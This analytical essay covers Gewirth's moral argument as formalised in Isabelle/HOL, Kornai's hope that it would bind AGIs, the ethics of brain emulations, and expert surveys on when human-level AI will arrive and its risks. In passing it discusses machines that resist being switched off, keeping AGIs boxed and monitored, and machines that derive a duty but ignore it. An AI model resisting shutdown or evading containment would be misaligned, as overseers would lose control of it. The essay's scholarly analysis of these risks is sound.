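Four years later, the logicians Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) took up the proposal in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*. They translated the argument into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a conclusion only if it follows logically from the stated premises. Isabelle accepted a proof that every prospective purposive agent has a claim right to its freedom and well-being. Gewirth's version fills 380 pages and the computer proof takes little more than one, so it meets Kornai's demand for a short argument. The premises of the computer proof are as follows.

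| Premise, in plain words | Source |
|---|---|
| If I act on a purpose, the purpose is good for me | Gewirth |
| If something is good for me, whatever I need for it is also good for me | Gewirth |
| Every purpose requires freedom and well-being | Gewirth |
| An agent can have freedom and well-being, and can lack them | Fuenmayor and Benzmüller |
| Whoever is an agent is one essentially, from every point of view | Fuenmayor and Benzmüller |
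| If something is possible, it ought to be the case given that I necessarily consider it good | Fuenmayor and Benzmüller |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, close to Gewirth's own words |
| Something is impossible exactly when somebody interferes with it | Fuenmayor and Benzmüller |

The proof shows that the conclusion follows from these premises. A program that searches for counterexamples also found a small imaginary world in which all the premises are true, so they do not contradict each other. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), automated provers helped find and fix minor faults in Gewirth's reasoning.

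The proof does not show whether the premises are true. The disputed move from "good for me" to "ought" now depends on the sixth premise in the table, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add because the argument did not work without it. They called it the weakest implicit premise they could find. Anybody who doubted step 5 can reject this premise and, with it, the conclusion. But critics such as Nielsen can now deny one exact sentence without having to search hundreds of pages for it.

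The last premise in the table is odd if read literally. If a landslide makes my well-being impossible, the premise implies that somebody has interfered with my well-being. The proof uses this premise to get from "my freedom ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere with it", so it depends heavily on the premise.

The October 2018 theorem is also stated from each agent's own point of view, so I have a right from my perspective and you have one from yours. A duty to respect others also requires me to accept your right from my perspective. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a proof of a stronger variant to their published files.

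They wanted to show that a computer could handle a complicated ethical theory, not to defend Gewirth, and they described their work as a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim. They planned to put the encoded theory into virtual agents and run experiments. Kornai was more confident in *Safety without alignment* (2023), which treats the formalisation as accomplished and concludes that Gewirth's principle binds any human or AGI if we accept his argument. That condition still applies because a proof checker tests only the reasoning, not the premises.

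### Why a proven duty might not move a machine

Kornai hoped that, if every premise is true, the principle would bind a machine as firmly as Sylow's theorem. By that theorem, a group whose number of elements is divisible by 9 has a subgroup of 9 elements, and no amount of intelligence can produce an exception. But the principle concerns what an agent ought to do, and agents can fail to do what they ought. The logic behind the computer proof requires this, since it counts something as an obligation only if it might not happen. So a machine could still kill people, though it would be violating a duty and, if Gewirth was right, contradicting itself.

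Bostrom had already used Hume's view that beliefs do not move people to act unless they also have a desire. Kornai discussed a similar objection by Robert Nozick, who observed that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons to be rational. Someone who does not mind being irrational can admit that the proof is correct and carry on as before.

Kornai had two main answers. One was that self-contradiction harms whoever lives with it. He cited Kierkegaard and Sartre, who disagreed about God but both regarded unwillingness to be oneself as despair. He admitted that people live with contradictions all the time, as when we think "I know I shouldn't, but" at every slice of cheesecake. A machine built without anything like despair would have even less trouble living with them.

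His other answer was that moral machines would restrain immoral ones. He hoped for a theorem that any system of logic that can prove more than a certain basic one also proves Gewirth's moral principle. Machines that reasoned better would then always arrive at the principle, and those that avoided it would fall behind. Kornai called his remarks on this speculative, and nobody has proved such a theorem. It would guarantee only that the strongest machines could derive the principle. A machine may derive it and use it only to predict how more scrupulous machines will behave.

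Kornai conceded that his bound could not make an AGI less dangerous than an exceptional human being, a category in which he included both Gandhi and new dictators. He also wrote that releasing AGIs would be "no less risky than raising another human", which is a far greater risk than one fatal error in 10⁶⁴ operations.

He also worried that a machine might accept the principle but fail to see that it covers people. Most people readily use earthworms as fishing bait, and people have often denied rights to their enemies by declaring them subhuman. Monkeys have mirror neurons, brain cells that respond to the actions of others, but a machine might have nothing similar. He suggested building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into machines that they would not want to lose it, deriving it from first principles, or having humanity treat its own members better so that a higher intelligence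 would have some reason to think well of us. The computer proof does not help here, because one of its premises implies that anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is an agent from everybody's, whereas a real machine has to work this out from what it perceives.

The argument does not apply to tools, because they have no purposes of their own. For this reason, Kornai considered semi-autonomous machines a greater threat than fully autonomous ones, and he held their makers responsible for what the machines do. In a 2025 lecture, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, he distinguished "players", who set their own goals, from everything else. He thought it would not be hard to turn a language model into a player. He also thought players would be easy to detect, because they have to declare themselves and by doing so would submit to Gewirth's principle. This is a weak test, since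 a program that has learned from human writing can produce the declaration whether or not it has any goals.

Under Gewirth's principle, an AGI that is an agent also has a right to freedom and well-being, but Kornai wanted to keep AGIs inside theorem provers until people were satisfied that they could let them out. *Safety without alignment* defends monitoring an AGI's thoughts by comparing it to using a baby monitor. The AGI would get privacy once it could argue cogently that it had a right to it. This settles the conflict only if people are willing to listen to the argument, and they would have an interest in rejecting it.

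### Sandberg on emulated animals

Sandberg's "Ethics of brain emulations" is about machines whose moral claim on us is easier to understand. To make a whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain, work out how its cells connect and influence each other, and simulate them on a computer. An accurate copy would behave as the original did.

Sandberg started from suffering, because an emulated mouse could not follow Gewirth's argument and might have no purposes in his sense. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's example of pinching an emulated mouse's tail. If the emulation works, the mouse will react much as a live one would. Someone who shares Searle's intuitions will say that a program can go through the steps of pain without feeling any, while someone who thinks pain consists in how brain cells act on one another will say that the mouse is in pain. No experiment can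 decide between them, because both expect the same behaviour.

Sandberg therefore proposed a precautionary rule. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, he thought it best to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties" as the animal it copies, and to treat it accordingly. Under this rule, laboratories must give an emulated mouse the care they owe a live one, whether or not they believe that software has feelings. A summary of one of his talks, IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), concludes that an experiment too painful for a living animal may be too painful for its emulation.

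The main argument for caution is that software is easy to copy, so a mistake about whether one emulated animal suffers is repeated in every copy. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that an emulated mouse feels pain, and a laboratory runs a painful experiment a million times, the expected number of suffering mice is 10,000. That is more than the number of live mice most laboratories would ever use.

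Requiring equal treatment for emulated and living animals also has a drawback. Emulations could eventually replace living animals in research, but a laboratory that had to treat both alike would have less reason to switch. If a painful test has to happen, an emulated mouse is a better choice than a live one, because the live mouse almost certainly suffers and the emulated one only may. A strict rule of equal treatment gives no reason to prefer the emulation. The rule works best as a limit on what people may do to emulations. To choose between an emulation and a live animal, a laboratory would have to consider how uncertain it is that the emulation suffers.

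Emulation would also make it easier to prevent suffering. Gizmodo's report on a talk by Sandberg described giving emulations virtual painkillers and attending to their quality of life. A programmer could in principle block the activity that corresponds to pain without the side effects of a drug. This would not help in research on pain itself, which requires the pain. BioEdge inferred from Sandberg's discussion that altering the software to produce pain might be wrong in itself.

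Creating virtual laboratory animals would require research on real ones. According to Inverse, Sandberg expected researchers to start with animals whose nervous systems are well understood, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and then move on to vertebrates such as mice. They would have to scan and study many brains before any emulation worked. Emulations would save animal lives only later, if they were accurate enough to replace experiments.

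### Rights for emulated people

Death is harder to define for an emulation than for a mouse. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly ends experience and identity. These reasons need not all apply when people can stop, copy and restore a mind. An emulated person might take a fatal risk and be restored from a backup without the memories made since. Sandberg called this a partial death and thought it seemed less bad than an ordinary one. How bad it is surely depends on what the person forgets. Losing an afternoon's memories is like forgetting a night of heavy drinking, but losing twenty years of them would destroy most of what the person had become.

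Sandberg raised several other rights that nobody with an ordinary body needs. One is the right to run in real time. If the owner of the computer slowed an emulation down a thousandfold, one day of its life would last nearly three years outside, and its friends would grow old within a month of its time. The owner could also read its memories, edit its character, copy it or erase it. Thieves could sell bootleg copies of it. People would have to decide who owns a brain scan, since its owner might otherwise own the person.

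Consent is also a problem, because the copying might damage an emulation and leave it confused and distressed. Shulman had worried in his talk at the conference that such damage would make early emulations untrustworthy. A volunteer can accept a risk for himself, but if the scan destroys his brain, the emulation that lives with the result did not exist when he consented. Whether he can consent for it depends on whether he and the emulation are the same person.

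If Gewirth's argument works, it applies more clearly here than Sandberg's precautionary rule. An emulated person who makes plans is a purposive agent, and so has a right to freedom and well-being even if nobody can show that it feels anything. Sandberg's rule alone reaches a similar result, since the original was a person and the copy could be one too.

Rights are of little use to an emulated mind on someone else's computer unless an institution enforces them. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argued in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics, and that several competing authorities would protect them better than a monopoly. With competing authorities, a mistreated emulation would have somewhere to go, and one authority's failure would not leave every emulation unprotected. But the owner of the emulation's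 computer may refuse to transfer it. Competing jurisdictions might also attract owners by offering weak protection, so some minimum standard would have to apply everywhere.

According to *Can software suffer?*, the publisher's announcement of the paper, Sandberg also discussed how emulations could affect the risk of human extinction. He wanted researchers to face the ethical questions before they had working emulations, which was easier to ask for in 2014, when no industry had an interest in the answers.

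### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Progress since then has followed the order that Sandberg expected, with insects well ahead of mammals. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model from such a map, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar. The model treats all neurons as the same kind of simple switch, does not learn, and leaves out most of the chemistry by which a brain changes its own state.

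Mammal brains are much harder to emulate. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of its brain, containing about half a billion connections. In November 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese institutions announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They based it on general data about mouse brains, so it does not copy any particular mouse, and nobody expects it to have a mouse's memories. The European Union spent hundreds of millions of euros on the Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023 without emulating a brain.

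As of 2026 nobody has emulated the whole brain of a mouse, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, but no program yet reproduces everything the living worm does. A wiring diagram records which cells connect but not how strongly each one affects the next, or how those strengths change with experience. Researchers still do not know how much of the missing detail an emulation needs, and Sandberg's case for feasibility depended on the answer.

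In practice, the precautionary rule hardly restricts anyone yet. Laboratories may do almost anything to a living fruit fly, so treating its emulation the same way adds almost no restrictions. The simulated mouse cortex is a harder case because Sandberg wrote his rule for emulated systems, and the simulation resembles mouse brains in general rather than copying a particular one. Language models fall further outside the rule because they have no original animal or person whose mental properties could serve as a starting point, so evidence about whether they can suffer has to come from elsewhere.

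## PT-AI 2013 in Oxford and the poll of AI experts

Few of the authors in the special issue were academic philosophers. Philosophers of AI met nine months after AGI-Impacts at the second PT-AI conference, which Müller held at St Antony's College, Oxford, on 21 and 22 September 2013. Most of them talked about subjects other than the risks of general AI. Müller also presented a poll in which he and Bostrom had asked AI experts when machines would match people at most jobs, and whether this would be good for humanity.

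### Forty-two talks, one of them on superintelligence

PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) lists eight keynotes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened the conference with "Rationality and Intelligence". Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts, closed it by asking what kind of computers brains are, if they are computers. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, spoke about how reality is becoming "AI-friendly". Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London discussed consciousness and the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts an action leaves unchanged. Michael Wheeler spoke about extended cognition, the idea that thinking can reach beyond the brain into tools. The other three speakers were Jean-Christophe Baillie of the robot maker Aldebaran; Theodore Berger, who was developing an implant to restore memory; and Selmer Bringsjord, who spoke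 about IBM's Watson.

The conference also had 34 shorter talks and 20 posters. In *PT-AI 2013*, Müller (2013) gave a rejection rate of 66 per cent for the talks, which implies about 100 submissions, compared with 39 for AGI-Impacts.

Going by titles, only one of the 42 talks was about superintelligence, Müller's own talk on the poll. The 2011 programme had five talks on superintelligence, its dangers or the copying of brains. Three other talks in 2013 were on related subjects. Scheutz argued that autonomous machines need moral competence, Brundage spoke on responsible innovation, and Robin Zebrowski gave a talk called "The Machine Uprising Has Been Delayed (Again)", whose subtitle presents theories of the extended mind as another challenge to AI. Some speakers may have discussed superintelligence in talks whose titles don't mention it.

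The organisers had not excluded the subject, since PT-AI listed "super-intelligence" among its 21 themes. A likelier explanation is that the people who cared most about it had just held their own conference. Armstrong and Yampolskiy, who had spoken in Thessaloniki, were not on the programme, and Sandberg only chaired the session on morals. Philosophers outside that small group did not take their place. While Müller presented the poll, the talk in the other room was about Heidegger and the being of robots.

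### Russell on bounded optimality

Russell asked what AI researchers should be trying to build. The traditional answer is the perfectly rational agent of Omohundro's formula, which no real machine has the time or memory to match. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian had rejected perfect rationality as a foundation for AI in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* and proposed bounded optimality instead. A machine *M* with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, as Russell (2017) explained in *Defining Intelligence*. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*) be the expected score of program *l* running on *M* in a class of environments *E*, where *U* is the measure of success. The bounded-optimal program is the *l* that maximizes *V*. In chess with a clock, a program that looks for the perfect move loses on time, and the best program for a given computer is one that uses its time well.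 A bounded-optimal program always exists because the set of programs is finite, whereas AIXI requires a calculation that no computer can finish.

The definition takes *U* as given. If somebody chooses *U* badly, the bounded-optimal program will pursue the wrong thing as well as its hardware allows. Omohundro had taken a similar approach with his "rationally shaped" systems and concluded that such machines would resist being switched off. Russell's printed chapter, "Rationality and Intelligence: A Brief Update", seems to add no such warning. It updates a 1997 article with newer technical work. Its abstract does not mention risk, and none of its references is about the dangers of AI. They include a paper by Good on principles of rationality, but not his paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

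In May 2014 Russell, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in a newspaper article that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Müller and Bostrom quoted the article in their paper on the poll, which is the last chapter of the same book.

Müller had planned to publish the proceedings early in 2014, but Springer published them in 2016, as *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*. dblp lists 33 chapters, including Müller's introduction. Only three are by keynote speakers: Russell, Bringsjord and Baillie. The final part, "Ethics", has four chapters, by Scheutz, by Brundage, by Marcello Guarini and Jordan Benko (on moral cognition), and by Müller and Bostrom. According to PT-AI, the book was downloaded 41,000 times in its first year.

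### Four groups and four questions

Some people feared that superintelligence would arrive within decades, while others ignored the idea or treated it as science fiction. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted to find out how expert opinion was distributed. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they put questions online and invited four groups to answer between November 2012 and May 2013.

| Group | Members | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
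|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in the 2011 Thessaloniki conference | 88 | 43 | 49 per cent |
| AGI | Participants in AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts | 111 | 72 | 65 per cent |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10 per cent |
| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search | 100 | 29 | 29 per cent |
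| All | | 549 | 170 | 31 per cent |

Müller and Bostrom counted the answer of anyone who belonged to two groups once for each group, so the 170 answers may have come from fewer than 170 people. They described the PT-AI group as mostly theorists, often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. The AGI group was committed to building general AI. Of the 170 answers, 107 came from computer scientists and 20 from philosophers.

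Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" because they would put some people off and suggest a particular camp to others. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later admitted that they should have said what "most" meant. If it means most entries on a list of occupations, a machine could qualify while being useless at driving, cooking, cleaning and selling, which employ many people. Such a machine would not qualify if "most" refers to the jobs that most people do.

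The questionnaire had four main questions:

1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI? Respondents could tick any of 17 options.
2. If science continues without major disruption, by what year will there be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that HLMI exists? Respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked "never".
3. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, how likely is it that machine intelligence will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years after that, and within 30 years?
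4. On the same assumption, how good or bad would the overall impact on humanity be in the long run? Respondents divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

### Dates and the step to superintelligence

The table gives the median answers to the second and third questions.

| Group | 10 per cent chance of HLMI | 50 per cent | 90 per cent | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
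|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15 per cent | 90 per cent |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5 per cent | 55 per cent |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10 per cent | 75 per cent |

The overall median year for an even chance was 2040, the same as the AGI group's median. That group gave 72 of the 170 answers, and the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The mean for all groups was 2081, because a few people chose very distant years. The January 2011 survey in Oxford had also produced a median of 2050. The 2040 median was 27 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala had found that people in every decade since the 1950s tended to predict AI at about that distance.

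Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of these figures. This hardly affects the 50 per cent date, for which seven people ticked "never", but 28 of 170 did so for the 90 per cent date. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers is at about the 60th percentile of the 142 that gave a year, so the 90 per cent date is probably later than 2075.

The groups differed more on superintelligence. The abstract reports that experts expect it less than 30 years after HLMI. This describes the AGI group, whose median probability was 90 per cent, but the median among the most cited researchers (the TOP100 group) was only 50 per cent. Someone with the TOP100 group's median views would see roughly one chance in four (0.5 × 0.5) that HLMI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence follows by 2080. For someone with the AGI group's median views, the chance that HLMI arrives by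 2040 and superintelligence follows by 2070 would be 45 per cent. The third question is also less demanding than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which the paper quotes. A machine could beat every human in most professions and still fall short in many of the "domains of interest" that the definition covers.

Cognitive science came top in the answers to the first question, with 48 per cent, followed by computational neuroscience and integrated cognitive architectures with 42 per cent each. Artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together produced the most general systems of 2026, got between 35 and 40 per cent. Copying a brain got 46 per cent in the AGI group and no votes among the TOP100. About 18 per cent, some 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two ticked "never" for even a 10 per cent chance of HLMI. Unless the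 others skipped the question about dates, some respondents contradicted themselves.

### Good or bad for humanity

For the fourth question Müller and Bostrom reported means instead of medians, in per cent:

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
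| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

The last two columns for all respondents add up to 31 per cent, hence the paper's claim that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. The totals were 35 and 36 per cent for the two conference groups, and 19 and 21 per cent for the Greek researchers and the TOP100. People with no connection to the organisers therefore saw about a one in five chance.

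Müller and Bostrom attribute this to a difference between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). But by their own description, the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work. The PT-AI and AGI groups were also alike in having attended conferences hosted by Müller or FHI. The AGI group received the questionnaire about ten days after AGI-Impacts, where most of them had spent two afternoons hearing about the dangers of general AI. That may help to explain why people trying to build it put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 per cent, three times the TOP100's figure.

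The paper reports these results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but the question was about HLMI. A respondent who expected machines to do most jobs about as well as a typical person but never much better could have been thinking of unemployment. So the figures are weak evidence of what respondents thought superintelligence would do.

### Who stayed away

The two conference groups made up 36 per cent of the people invited but gave 68 per cent of the answers. Their members knew who was asking, which probably explains why they replied more often, and many had come to the conferences because the subject interested them. The overall figures mostly reflect these two groups, so the TOP100 figures are a better guide to established AI researchers, though they rest on 29 people.

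The low response rate makes even those figures uncertain. About 15 of the 29 respondents expected an even chance of HLMI by 2050 or earlier. Depending on the views of the 71 who did not answer, between 15 and 86 per cent of the hundred shared that expectation. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about those 71, and there is some reason to think that sceptics were less likely to respond. Dreyfus, who had given the opening keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He told Müller and Bostrom that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

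The invitation to the TOP100 may have put off others like him. It said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave the full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It also asked people to respond even if they thought the exercise futile.

Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias. They randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later than the median but earlier than the mean. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that the sample was too small to be confident, but said they had found no support for the concern about bias. The check is even weaker than they acknowledged, because 25 people still did not respond, and the three who did so when pressed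 are unlikely to have been the most hostile.

An older poll suggests that sceptics were missing from the poll of 2012 and 2013. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, the audience voted with wireless devices, so nobody had to decide whether to return a questionnaire. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent of the 123 voters chose "never" and another 41 per cent chose more than 50 years. In the later poll, only 4 per cent said there would never be an even chance of HLMI. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, which must account for part of the gap, but probably not all of a tenfold difference.

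Despite these objections, the poll still shows that at least some leading AI researchers took the danger seriously. Even if all 71 members of the TOP100 who did not respond had put the chance of existential catastrophe given HLMI at zero, the average over the whole hundred would be 0.29 × 8, or about 2.3 per cent. That is a little under the 3 per cent that Müller considered enough to justify research. Müller and Bostrom said that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions. They also argued for research on grounds that don't depend on the poll, saying that nobody has given a compelling reason to think that progress in AI will stop or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity.

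### The surveys of 2026

Müller and Bostrom thought it would be interesting to repeat their exact questionnaire later, but the longest series of comparable results comes from AI Impacts. It has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in four surveys since 2016, using its own definition of HLMI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other large survey, regularly questioning a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026.

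| Survey | Milestone | Median year for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | People could automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A commercial system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

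These milestones are very different. A machine that writes better contracts than nearly any lawyer but cannot mend a pipe might meet the institute's definition but would not meet AI Impacts' definition. A workforce of robots with average skills would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not the institute's. The institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI is first built. AI Impacts asked when the technology would be possible, and the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told people to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

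The institute's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. To compare it with the others, we need the year by which the experts' overall probability reaches 50 per cent, which is when their conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8). They put the conditional probability at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so a straight line between the two gives a date in the late 2050s. The experts may be too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

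The two results from AI Impacts show how much wording matters. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, yet the surveyed researchers placed the second milestone 56 years after the first. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which counts Müller and Bostrom's poll among the major surveys, lists such framing effects as a limitation of surveys in general, along with the risk that optimists about AI are more likely to take part. Müller and Bostrom asked about professions, and people seem to give later dates when they think about whole jobs, so a question about tasks might have produced earlier medians.

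Expert opinion has moved towards the AGI group. In 2016, researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, and in later rounds the date moved to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Any machine that meets the AI Impacts definition also meets Müller and Bostrom's easier one, so people who expect the harder milestone by 2042 should expect the easier one by then too. In 2013 it was reasonable to discount a median of 2040 because it came from enthusiasts. Researchers who don't share that enthusiasm now give almost the same date for a harder milestone, which shows that the enthusiasts' view has spread but doesn't show that it is right.

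AI Impacts had a lower response rate than Müller and Bostrom. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. But a low rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and AI Impacts did more to guard against this. According to its *FAQ*, the invitations did not mention risk, and it paid respondents to take part. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 5 per cent, as everyone else. Researchers at the leading AI companies are still probably under-represented, since they now publish less at these venues.

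By December 2024 that median had risen to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. A few very high answers can pull a mean well above the median. Müller and Bostrom published only a mean for existential catastrophe, also 18 per cent, so their typical respondent may have thought it much less likely than that. Their question also assumed that HLMI would exist, which should push the answers up, while AI Impacts asked about future advances in AI without assuming this. The TOP100 is the group in the earlier poll most like the AI Impacts sample, and its mean was 8 per cent. AI researchers as a whole therefore seem to have become more worried since 2013, though the TOP100 figure comes from only 29 people, too few for a firm comparison.

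## The editor's doubts, the readership of the issue and the 2016 book

Müller cited the expert poll in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial to the special issue, two years before the poll came out in print. He wrote that technical experts thought high-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050, and described it as intelligence "that surpasses human ability in nearly all respects". This overstates the result, because the questionnaire asked about a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Elsewhere he was more cautious than most of the issue's other contributors, and he ended by asking whether anyone could do rigorous work on the subject yet.

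### "Impacts" and the 3 per cent

Müller dropped "impacts" from the title because of what people had submitted, but the submissions are weak evidence of what general AI would do. The conference already had "risks" in its name, the organisers had asked about safety and control, and the only prize was for work on safety, so people who expected mainly benefits had little reason to submit anything. On average, the poll's respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. Benefits also matter to the original call's question about which research directions people should avoid, because avoiding a technology means losing whatever good it would have done.

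Müller's case for research rested on the analogy of a plane with a 3 per cent chance of crashing. A passenger who gets off is certain to avoid the crash, whereas research might not reduce the danger. The research is worth doing if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* the share of that danger that research would remove, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the research. For human extinction in 2014, *L* was about 7 billion lives. With *p* at 3 per cent and *r* at one in a thousand, research would save 210,000 lives on average, which would justify almost any budget. With *r* at one in a billion, it would save an average of a fifth of a life.

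The comparison covers *p* and *L* but leaves out *r*. Müller's doubts at the end of the editorial largely concern *r*, because research on a machine that people cannot understand would remove little of the danger. He could answer that nobody can know *r* before trying, and that a few conferences are a cheap way to find out. That is a good reason to start a field, but people would need evidence that the work helps to go on funding it.

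### The word "singularity"

In a closing note on terminology, Müller observed that none of his authors used "singularity" for the future development of AI, and that only one submission had the word in its title or subtitle. He saw this as evidence that academics no longer took the word seriously. He associated it with techno-optimism, transhumanism (the movement to enhance human beings through technology) and Kurzweil, who in his view ignored the difficulties and risks of AI by equating intelligence with computing power.

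The submissions are weak evidence, since the call for papers did not use the word "singularity" either and authors tend to borrow a call's vocabulary. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor, Søraker and colleagues, 2012), which Springer published in April 2013 under a 2012 copyright date, is better evidence. Omohundro, Yampolskiy and Ben Goertzel all wrote for it, and none of them put "singularity" in a chapter title, according to its table of contents in *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Bostrom also wrote at the start of *Superintelligence* that the book was not about the ideas people group under that term.

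Müller was describing the habits of the people who came to Oxford more than those of academics in general, and the word "singularity" was more accepted outside this circle. Hutter, who devised AIXI, praised *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2013 because the singularity had finally become a scientifically acceptable topic. Shanahan, a keynote speaker at PT-AI 2013, wrote an introduction to the subject for general readers. *AI and the Singularity* reprints papers published in the journal *Information* in 2018 and 2019.

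A critic could say that the ideas stayed the same when the word was dropped. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman argues that transhumanists made their movement respectable by replacing its optimism with a concern about safety and existential risk. There are personal links, since Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But the danger from a machine with a badly chosen goal depends on its abilities, not on what the people who warn about it believe about human enhancement.

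### Machines without goals

Müller gave more weight to a problem of method. He listed three ways people hoped to make superintelligence safe. Its makers could give it friendly goals, they could control it or shut it in a "box" that limits its contact with the world, or they could trust that anything so intelligent would already be good. He thought all three assume an agent with goals, rather like us. A superintelligence might instead have no goals and no individuality, perhaps because it lacked consciousness, desires or a body. In his view, Dreyfus, Searle and later cognitive scientists had given reasons to think that AI was unlikely to develop into a full agent.

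He was wrong to include the box, because limiting what a system can reach works just as well when the system has no goals. But he was right about the other two approaches and most of the special issue, since Omohundro, Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, and Potapov and Rodionov all wrote about machines that pursue goals.

The reply to Müller is that the argument for risk needs goals only in a thin sense. A heat-seeking missile feels nothing, but the pilot it is chasing should treat it as if it wanted to hit the plane. A machine has goals in this sense if it compares actions by their outcomes and chooses those that lead to outcomes of a certain kind. Müller distinguished such a "technical 'utility function'" from real goals. But even if real goals require experience and computers have none, a computer can still do everything Omohundro feared the chess robot would do.

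A very capable system might also lack goals in the thin sense, for example if it only made predictions. But a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone asks it which action is most likely to bring about a certain result, carries out the action, reports what happened and asks again. Omohundro had explained that people would want to do this because systems that act on their own are faster and cheaper. Language models began as predictors of text, and companies later trained them to use computers and carry out long tasks. Müller was right that powerful AI need not start out as an agent, but this gave people little protection.

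### Goals and experience

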